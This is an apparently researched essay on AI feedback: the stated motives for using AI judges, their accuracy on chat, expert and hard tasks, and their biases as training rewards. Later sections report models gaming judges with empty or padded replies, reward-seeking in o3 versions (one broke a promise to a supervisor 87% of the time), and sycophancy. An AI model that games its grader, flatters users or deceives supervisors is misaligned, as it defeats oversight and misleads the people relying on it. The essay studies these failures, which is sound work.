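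Anthropic's release post for the paper by Bai and colleagues repeats the abstract and gives no other reasons, but it links to an April 2023 leaflet on the method under the label "Policy Memo". In the leaflet, Anthropic still mentions models that exceed human abilities, but explains "scalable" as needing much less time and fewer resources than collecting tens of thousands of human labels. Anthropic also tells policymakers that the method "improves model performance and reduces costs of AI alignment", which gives developers an incentive to adopt it. Anthropic omits the two conditions on the supervisor, but warns that the method is no substitute for testing a system before release.

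The sentence about incentives is essentially step 2 of the optimists' argument, that firms adopted AI feedback because it pays. Anthropic made this claim in April 2023 as a prediction about other developers.

### Cheaper labels and stronger judges

Lee and colleagues make a simpler case. They open their abstract by saying that good preference labels are expensive, and they estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They add that cheaper and faster labels make alignment feasible for more developers. They make no argument about supervising systems that outperform people.

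Lee and colleagues' main experiment also avoids that problem, because the labeller was a much larger version of PaLM 2 than the model being trained. In another experiment, on summaries, the labeller was the same size as the model being trained. Its labels matched people's 62.7% of the time, compared with 78% for the large labeller. Evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the large labeller. They present this as a step towards models that improve themselves, which is a performance reason.

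*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes human feedback as limited by "time, labor, and human capability". It calls AI feedback scalable because such feedback costs less to collect and improves with the labelling model. The second reason could in principle justify using AI labels on work beyond human ability, but the paper's more immediate aim was to give developers of open models the training data they lacked. GPT-4 supplied the labels and was far more capable than the models trained on them.

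A developer building the most capable model in the world cannot do the same, because there is no stronger model to supply the labels.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that systems beyond human level need "superhuman feedback", because a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability. Their concern is the model's capability, not that people will miss dangerous behaviour, and they left safety evaluation to future work.

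Training their model on its own judgements for two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings of pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Agreement with human rankings cannot show that feedback has become superhuman, because a judge scores lower when it is right and people are wrong. Two later papers on models that judge their own work also give practical reasons. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes the wide use of AI judges partly to their "cost-effectiveness", and *RLSR* (2025) presents no longer needing "extensive human-annotated data" as a benefit.

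### Two sets of reasons at OpenAI

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues give cost, speed and better answers as reasons for OpenAI's method of grading replies by written rules. They argue that human safety labels are expensive and go out of date when the company changes its policy. Labellers also fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. When ranking replies about self-harm, some favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

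The researchers' attempt to train a comparison model on human labels shows why speed matters. The first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Its training data contained too few examples of refusals marked as bad. The researchers discovered this only after training, so they had to add such examples and train again. With written rules, they could penalise a needless refusal as soon as the model produced one.

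Members of the research team then rated answers from the corrected model and from one trained with rules, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules and an AI judge | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two percentages in one score:

F1 = 2 × safe × useful / (safe + useful)

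The model trained with rules scores 97.1 and the one trained on human labels scores 91.7. The formula gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight, so a developer who considered harmful answers much worse could reasonably have chosen the human labels. The main gain was in usefulness, which is also what customers notice. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces human supervision and may magnify a model's biases. They also say that it suits rules that are easy to judge and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

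McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built CriticGPT for a very different reason. They argue that models will soon produce work that even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess, and that RLHF will then reach its limit. They see the purpose of scalable oversight as improving the human judge, not making the model more capable. They do not claim to save money on labels. A contractor who uses CriticGPT still has to read the code, so the developer pays for both the contractor and the model. OpenAI gave the same reason for building CriticGPT in its release post, but warned that some answers may be too complex for even an expert with AI help to judge.

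### Tasks without a mechanical check

DeepSeek and Moonshot both used AI feedback for mainly practical reasons, since no program could check open-ended work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also reports "notable alignment effects", which seems to mean better results in subjective evaluations.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the same reason for rubrics, which extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make the result depend heavily on the judge. In these cases, developers used AI judges because they could not check the results mechanically, and the cost of human labels was not the main reason.

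*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) is about training on human preferences that better represent the public, and it uses AI judges only to evaluate the results. Its test has 40 questions for each of 75 principles from earlier research, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for AI. Each model had to answer all 3,000 questions, and AI judges made it practical to apply the standards people had set to that many answers.

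| Publication | Main reasons | Short quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Supervising stronger systems, fewer harmful answers, fewer labels, faster changes | "far fewer human labels" |
| Anthropic's leaflet | Fewer harmful answers, lower cost, better performance | "reduces costs of AI alignment" |
| Lee and colleagues | Lower cost, faster labelling | "over 10x cheaper" |
| Cui and colleagues | Lower cost, better open models | "lower cost" |
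| Yuan and colleagues | Better performance, eventually beyond human level | "superhuman feedback" |
| Mu and colleagues | Lower cost, faster changes, fewer harmful answers and needless refusals | "cost- and time-efficient" |
| McAleese and colleagues | Supervising stronger systems | "fundamentally limited" (of RLHF) |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Better performance | "self-improvement" |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Training on more kinds of task | "beyond verifiable domains" |
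| *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* | Evaluation on a large scale | "scalable proxy" |

These are mostly well-known papers, not a random sample, so the number of rows that mention a reason is weak evidence of how common that reason is.

### Was either motive a cover for the other?

The published papers suggest that Anthropic's talk of supervising powerful AI was not a cover for saving money on labels. There are some grounds for suspicion, because Constitutional AI's experiments did little to test supervision of stronger systems, and a company that presents itself as focused on safety benefits from describing product work as safety research. But Bai and colleagues stated the saving in their abstract, and they volunteered that less human feedback could mean less human observation, which hardly helps to sell the method. Researchers also did not need a cover story,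 since Lee and colleagues and Cui and colleagues openly complained about the cost of human labels, and a leading machine learning conference published both papers.

There is little support for the opposite suspicion, that safety researchers talked about savings to get firms to adopt their work. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's leaflet, since the company plainly expected lower costs to persuade developers. But Anthropic wrote the leaflet for policymakers and introduced the method in its first sentences as a new approach to AI safety, so it was not hiding the safety aim. It may have mentioned savings to reassure policymakers that firms could afford the method. The suspicion doesn't fit Lee and colleagues or Cui and colleagues either, because nothing in their papers suggests they had a safety aim to hide.

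Small differences in wording are poor evidence for either suspicion. In their main abstract, Mu and colleagues mention a "costly need" to add or relabel data. *Rule Based Rewards for fine-grained LLM Safety*, a workshop paper on the same method, has almost the same sentence in its abstract, without the word "costly".

A researcher can sincerely care about both safety and cost, because up to a point they require the same work. Suppose a team pays for 1,000 hours of human labelling and a model can take over 900 of them. The team could cut its labelling budget by 90%, or it could have people spend the 900 hours on the answers that are hardest to judge. Both plans need the same AI labeller. Bai and colleagues want less but better human supervision, which could lead to either plan.

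The safety and cost motives would lead to different decisions if AI labels remained cheap but became less reliable than careful human judgement. A team that wanted better oversight would have to bring people back or pay for a better method, while one that mainly wanted savings might keep using the AI labels.

### What companies have said about adopting AI feedback

Managers' reasons for using a method may differ from researchers' reasons for developing it. The closest thing to a company's own explanation of why it uses AI feedback is OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. In it, OpenAI describes collecting human feedback for routine, repetitive tasks as often inefficient, and points out that a policy change can make old labels useless. OpenAI also says that rule-based rewards made training "faster and more cost-effective", and that it has used them since GPT-4's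 launch. The explanation doesn't mention supervising systems that people cannot judge. OpenAI wrote it in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 came out, so it may not fully reflect what managers thought at launch.

The gap between researchers and managers is smaller at Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-authored the Constitutional AI paper. The motives stated in that paper are therefore better evidence of the company's reasons than those in a paper by junior staff would be. They suggest that Anthropic wanted both cheaper supervision and a way to oversee stronger systems, but they don't show which mattered more when it decided what to put into Claude.

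Lambert attributes the growth of research on AI judges to the cost of preference data. That supports the cost explanation, but it is one expert's account of a research field, not testimony from the people who approved the use of AI feedback at each company.

OpenAI's use of its two methods also fits the view that firms adopt what saves time and money. It used rule-based rewards in its main models but later described CriticGPT as not having been suitable for practical deployment. This is only one pair of methods, though, and CriticGPT's false alarms could explain the difference just as well.

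The published reasons therefore support step 2 of the optimists' argument. OpenAI reports savings and DeepSeek reports better performance, and neither says it accepted a worse model for safety. The reasons support step 5, the forecast that firms will fund supervision of systems that outperform people, less strongly. Anthropic cited such supervision as one reason for Constitutional AI, but it also cited savings. OpenAI cited it for CriticGPT, but not for the rules used in its main models.

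Companies also choose what to publish. A firm has good reason to announce a method that is both cheaper and safer, but little reason to reveal that it switched because a rival had, or because AI labels were worse than human labels but good enough. Better evidence would come from labelling budgets before and after the change, the internal tests that managers saw, and interviews with the people who decided.

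## How accurate AI judges are on harder tasks

Developers have mostly used AI judges on work that people could have judged themselves. This may be because AI judges fail on harder work, or only because people can judge most of what chatbots do. Researchers have built test sets for AI judges that help decide between these explanations, but the results depend on how they score the judges.

### Agreement and accuracy

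Most tests give the judge pairs of answers. Researchers can count how often it picks the answer that people preferred or, in pairs where only one answer is correct, how often it picks that one. Guessing scores about 50% either way.

The two scores come apart when people make mistakes. Suppose people pick the correct answer in 80% of pairs, a judge picks it in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

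0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

If people are right 80% of the time, a judge that copied every human judgment, including the mistakes, would agree with them 100% of the time but also be right only 80% of the time. Ranking judges by their agreement with people would therefore place it above a more accurate judge.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that on hard questions, crowdworkers short of time may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. Scoring AI judges against known answers avoids this problem but limits the test to questions that somebody has already settled.

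### Everyday chat

AI judges had roughly reached their present accuracy on ordinary chat by 2023, when researchers used GPT-4 to judge MT-Bench. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on 313 MT-Bench pairs where people had a clear preference, and the judges agreed with people between 80% and 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 83.1%, and Qwen3.5-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 81.5%. Because people agree with each other only about four times in five, a better judge has little room to score higher.

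Some of the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which home workout plan was better. All 19 found one plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, so they differed mainly in which quality they valued more. Seven people showed the same pattern on a small set of cases.

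Taste explains only part of the disagreement between judges. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time. More capable judges might agree more often.

### Harder pairs with known answers

For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues started from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, making 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style reveal little about which is correct.

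*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice harder by requiring the judge to pick the one good answer out of four, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 56.6% | Not reported |
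| o3-mini at high effort, early 2025 | 80.9% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not reported | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 2026 | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning, 2026 | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 2026 | 94.7% | 88.5% |

The 2026 figures come from Subramanian, who scored JudgeBench more leniently. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave no credit when a judge's verdict changed with the order, while Subramanian averaged the two results. This difference in scoring accounts for little of the improvement. Even if each of Opus 5.5's mistakes had occurred in only one of the two orders, it would have scored 89% under the older rule. The RewardBench 2 comparison is less precise, because Subramanian used a sample of 300 prompts.

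AI feedback therefore extends beyond easy tasks. The best current judges are correct on about 95% of pairs that Tan and colleagues considered too hard for crowdworkers to evaluate reliably. This supports the optimists on work that needs an expert judge, at least where the expert could look up the answer.

Cheap judges do much worse. Haiku 5.5 is wrong on 30% of the JudgeBench pairs. Subramanian raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 65.6% to 84.0% by letting it reason before answering, but each judgement then took about two minutes on a laptop. A developer who moves from chat to harder tasks has to give up part of the saving that made AI labels attractive.

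"Known" answers can also be uncertain. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models classify each answer as accurate or inaccurate, kept only the answers on which the models agreed, and spot-checked the results. If both models made the same mistake about an answer, a judge that assessed it correctly would lose a point.

### Grading without knowing the answer

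A judge without an answer key has to get its standard from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that it works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers. The chance that it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, counting a tie as half, is then:

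1/2 + (c × k − 1) / (2 × (k − 1))

For questions with four options, the formula gives 50% for a judge that is right 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing, and 80% for a judge that is right 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit because a judge may make the same mistake as the model it is grading and so approve a wrong answer. Models trained on similar data are especially likely to share mistakes.

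One experiment recorded an AI judge's scores while a program with the correct answers made all the real decisions. The judge could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones in research mathematics, where its own ability was near the level of guessing, but its scores were usable on factual questions and graduate science. The reported limit is the judge's ability, so it should recede as models improve.

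Judging an answer can be easier than solving the problem when the answer contains a visible fault. A judge can reject a solution for a wrong unit or a single invalid step, even if it could not have produced a correct solution itself. Tan and colleagues compared the two abilities by having models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the answers.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Solving the question | Judging the pair |
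|---|---|---|
| Maths | 59% | 75% |
| Coding | 74% | 60% |
| All questions | 55% | 57% |

In coding, all four models in the comparison solved more problems than they judged correctly. This is probably because a model writing a program can choose a method it knows well, while a judge has to follow someone else's method and think of the rare input that breaks it. For the models of 2024, coding was an exception to Leike's rule that evaluating work is easier than producing it. The exception may not last, since o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

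With a reference answer, a judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer for each prompt and gave it to 14 "decision models", cheap judges that return a probability without writing any text. With the reference, 11 of them scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench, about level with the best reasoning judges. The weakest model's score rose from 67% to 88%. Picking the best of 16 answers with a decision model called Jev cost about half a cent per prompt, including the cost of writing the reference. Having GPT-5.6 reason about the answers itself cost 16 times as much.

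Judging with a reference still requires a capable model, because writing the reference is the hard part. GPT-5.6 wrote it here, and a mistake in it would have affected every comparison. On RewardBench 2, references lowered the scores of the two best decision models by five points or more, probably because many of the prompts have no single correct answer.

Answer keys help most when the judge has no way to work out the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, many of which depended on statistics from a collection of research. It measured agreement with the true verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

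Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Without the key, Claude Opus reached 0.56 and rejected 31% of the correct answers. Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, reached 0.67 with the key.

The small model's mistakes still mattered, because only 20.4% of the answers were correct. It accepted 83.4% of those and 10.3% of the wrong ones, so it approved this share of all answers:

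0.204 × 0.834 + 0.796 × 0.103 = 25.2%

About a third of the answers the AI judge approved were wrong. A judge equally likely to approve a wrong answer would do little harm on an easy task, where few answers are wrong, but on a hard task a large part of what a model learns to imitate could be mistaken.

### Physicians and lawyers

Expert tasks rarely have an answer key, so researchers compare AI judges with experts, and experts with each other. In an early test, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists in dietetics and mental health agreed with each other noticeably more often than they agreed with an AI judge that had no rubric. Later comparisons mostly use a rubric. In *PRBench* (2025), for example, experts and AI judges marked answers to professional questions criterion by criterion. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language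 models* (2026) gives the figures for MedHELM, which used a jury of AI judges on clinical tasks.

| Test | Measure | AI judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, no rubric | Same answer preferred | 60–64% | 72–75% |
| MedHELM | Correlation of ratings | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| *PRBench*, with rubrics | Kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |

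In the two later tests, the AI judge matched the experts about as well as they matched each other. That is a modest standard, because experts often disagree even about narrow criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Japanese physicians judged whether answers to patients met each criterion in a rubric, and they agreed 75.6% of the time. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, that gives a kappa of (0.756 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.51, the figure the researchers report.

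HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, includes 60,896 grades from physicians for checking AI judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated part of this check and found that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the criteria an answer met and those it missed get equal weight. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese test, reports 0.83 for its own judge over 82,500 decisions. The answers and criteria differ, so the higher figure does not prove that the judge is better. HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases and covers clinicians' own queries. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring corrects for length because longer answers can sway an AI grader.

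In law, the results are similar on average but less reassuring in detail. On items marked by both, the judge chosen for *Legal Research Bench* (2026) passed 66.3% and the experts passed 67.7%, with a kappa of 0.72 between them. In *LEXam* (2025), a panel of AI judges passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on 50 exam answers. *BenGER* (2026) ran a version of that test on answers to German legal problems, and GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI. The failure matters more for AI feedback, because AI writes nearly all the answers that a judge scores in training. A stronger judge might have passed, though. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another, and their marks for a single answer typically spanned 24 points.

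Much of the judges' success on expert work comes from the rubric. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a detailed rubric raised the correlation between AI and expert scores on financial models from 0.20 to 0.62, although the judge still overrated AI work. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of health assistants, agreement with clinicians (measured by kappa) rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when small yes-or-no criteria replaced a single overall score.

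An AI judge can also grade wrongly by correctly applying a bad criterion. Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan, where a criterion about a foreign cough syrup would have penalised a true statement about the local product. Among the criteria they changed, grading by the translated version instead of the adapted one reversed the verdict on 17.7%, compared with 7.3% when the same grading was repeated. An AI model drafted most of the changes, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but physicians had to check them all.

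### Better judges and unsettled questions

Optimists can argue that any weakness in today's judges is temporary, and results on JudgeBench support this. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, the highest of the 2024 models that Tan and colleagues tested, and Opus 5.5 scored 95% about two years later. Chen and colleagues argue that a judge's ability to grade answers depends on its ability to solve the problems itself. If they are right, each new generation of models should also be better at judging.

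But the models being judged also improve, while JudgeBench's wrong answers came from GPT-4o in 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, because it now had to spot its own mistakes. Developers such as Moonshot have used a model to judge itself during training, so they face this harder task. A score of 95% on an old model's mistakes probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 would catch the mistakes of models from its own generation.

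Nobody has shown comparable gains on questions where experts disagree. In *PRBench*, GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, so a later judge could give better verdicts than either expert and still score no higher on agreement. AI judges also agree with one another less on such work. *GIM* (2026), a test of problems that combine several skills, reports a kappa of 0.87 between judges on quantitative reasoning and 0.68 on a more subjective category. Later events, such as a patient's illness becoming clear, could settle some disagreements and would test judges better than another panel of opinions.

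In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

Their evidence is about how well agents do the work, and the maths and coding results show that a model can be better or worse at judging work than at doing it. Still, if the agents had recognised what was wrong with their papers, they could have tried to fix it before submitting. A direct test would give an AI judge the same papers without the reviews and see whether it rejected them for the experts' reasons.

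## Biases of AI judges when they supply the training reward

An AI judge that grades a fixed set of answers accurately can still be a poor source of reward, because training amounts to a search for answers the judge overrates. In most experiments, quality improves at first. If training goes on long enough, quality stalls or falls while the judge's scores keep rising.

### Why 90% accuracy may not be enough

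Suppose a judge scores 90% of answers correctly but scores the other 10%, which are of average quality, above all the rest. If a developer has the judge choose the best of n answers to a prompt, it will choose an overrated one whenever the batch contains at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a judge that is right 99% of the time.

| Answers to choose from | 90% judge picks an overrated answer | 99% judge picks an overrated answer |
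|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 500 | Almost always | 99% |

When choosing among 64 answers, the 90% judge does no better than chance. The 99% judge falls to chance only with more answers. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model learns to write more of the answers the judge overrates.

Not every judge with 90% accuracy is this bad. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time because it makes small random errors on all answers, and both the errors and the quality of the answers follow a bell curve. Of 64 answers, the one it scores highest would be about 95% as far above average quality as the one a perfect judge would pick. The danger comes from judges that score particular kinds of answer far too highly, and an accuracy figure does not show whether a judge does this.

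### How large the biases are

Researchers usually test for a bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reports several such tests.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Show two similar answers in both orders | GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46%, Claude v1 24% |
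| Length | Pad an answer by repeating its list in other words | GPT-4 preferred the padded answer 9% of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 91% |
| Own style | Compare a model's win rate under its own judging and under human judging | GPT-4 rated itself 10% higher, Claude v1 25% higher, GPT-3.5 no higher |

The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that models favour their own answers. The verdicts of current judges also depend much less on the order in which the answers appear. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on JudgeBench implies that order changed its verdict on at most about 11% of the pairs, although those pairs differ more clearly in quality than those in the MT-Bench test.

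Order bias probably does the least harm in training, because a model cannot control where its answer appears. A model can, however, exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. In a study by Stanford's AlpacaEval group, an AI judge compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be wordy or concise. The wordy answers won 64% of their comparisons and the concise ones won 23%.

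A model can also control its tone. Researchers test how tone affects a judge's scores by adding expressions of certainty or doubt to an otherwise identical answer. In EMBER, a 2024 test of this kind, judges including GPT-4o gave lower scores to answers with such expressions, and the penalty was larger for doubt than for certainty. Training with such a judge could teach a model to stop admitting when it is unsure.

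In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 favored replies that agreed with the user. They took common misconceptions, wrote replies that either agreed with the user or corrected them, and scored the replies with the model. Agreement scored higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still won 45% of the time.

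### High scores for empty answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that AI judges can give top scores to a model that doesn't attempt the task. Its "null model" gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, yet achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after a correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers had designed the reply to exploit the judges, and a model in training would be unlikely to find it by chance.

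A model can learn simpler versions of this trick on its own during training. Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they were training had begun to give very short replies with no solution in them, because an AI judge accepted these as matching the correct answer. They largely fixed the fault by training a judge on examples of such replies. This protects against the replies they knew about, but a model in training may find others that the judge wrongly accepts.

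### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training continues to raise the score after real quality has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI using versions of GPT-3. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on 90,000 of its labels, then optimised a language model against these, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

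True quality rose, peaked and then fell, while the scores from the smaller reward models kept climbing. For the best-of-n method, the curve fits a simple formula:

True quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the model's drift, a measure of how far its answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up. Drift itself depends only on the number of answers and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the results would be:

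| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 1 | 0.6 |
| 150 | About 2 | 0.8 (the peak) |
| 22,000 | About 3 | 0.6 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. For reinforcement learning, the best fit replaces β × d with β × log d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

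Larger reward models and more labels led to better true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more, which is mildly reassuring. However, this comparison covered only two model sizes, both tiny by today's standards.

Gao and colleagues also show mathematically that random, bell-shaped noise in the scores would slow the improvement in true quality but never reverse it. Quality did fall in their experiments, so the reward models must have had more serious weaknesses than random noise, as the first 90% judge does.

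Developers cannot avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a model directly on preference labels. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts served as the measure of true quality.

Rubrics give a judge less freedom, but a model can still learn to satisfy the criteria without improving its answers. That may be one reason the rubric training by Gunjal and colleagues raised scores much more on a test graded by the model that had supplied the reward than on a test with known answers.

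### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can learn to exploit a judge even if it has no internal representation of the judge. It may also learn to infer what the judge rewards and act on that, a tendency called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task well, as long as the judge rewards good work.

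Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the developer's by giving them false beliefs about both. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, some saying that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and others that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style their documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents have to give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences, because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

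The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership that didn't involve the grader.

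In another test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

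The grader in these documents was an automatic code grader, so the experiment is evidence about reinforcement learning in general, not AI judges in particular. It matters for AI judges because a model that looks for whatever its grader rewards can gain more reward from a biased grader. Released models also show signs of this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

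The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on one model, which may have had far less reinforcement learning than o3. The size of the effect also varied widely among models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

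### Why such traits spread

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if answers with that trait score above average, even when the trait didn't cause the higher scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with small models. The researchers added a label to some answers, and labeled answers became more common during training when the label was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait cannot spread this way if no answer has it at the start.

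*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea to make forecasts. A trait's advantage is how much higher answers with that trait score than the alternatives, and the larger the advantage, the faster the trait's odds of appearing increase. If a fault appeared in 1% of answers and its odds doubled every ten training steps, it would appear in half of all answers after about 66 steps. Beam's developers fitted one constant to a single run, then used measurements from before training to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions correlated well with the results (r = 0.79). The approach also predicted whether a change in the reward would amplify or suppress a particular kind of misbehaviour.

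Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that spreading the same amount of compute over more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as reward-seeking.

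An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, explains the reasoning with a toy model. Asking what the grader rewards may help on nearly every task, while a trick learned for one kind of task is of little use elsewhere, so each time the asking succeeds, the habit grows stronger everywhere. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and doesn't involve seeking reward. Varied training should therefore encourage useful general skills too, and it is unclear which effect would be larger in a commercial model.

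### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The new reward that OpenAI blamed came from human feedback, although people sometimes cite the update as a failure of AI feedback.

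OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It doesn't say whether that main signal came from human labels, an AI judge or both. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

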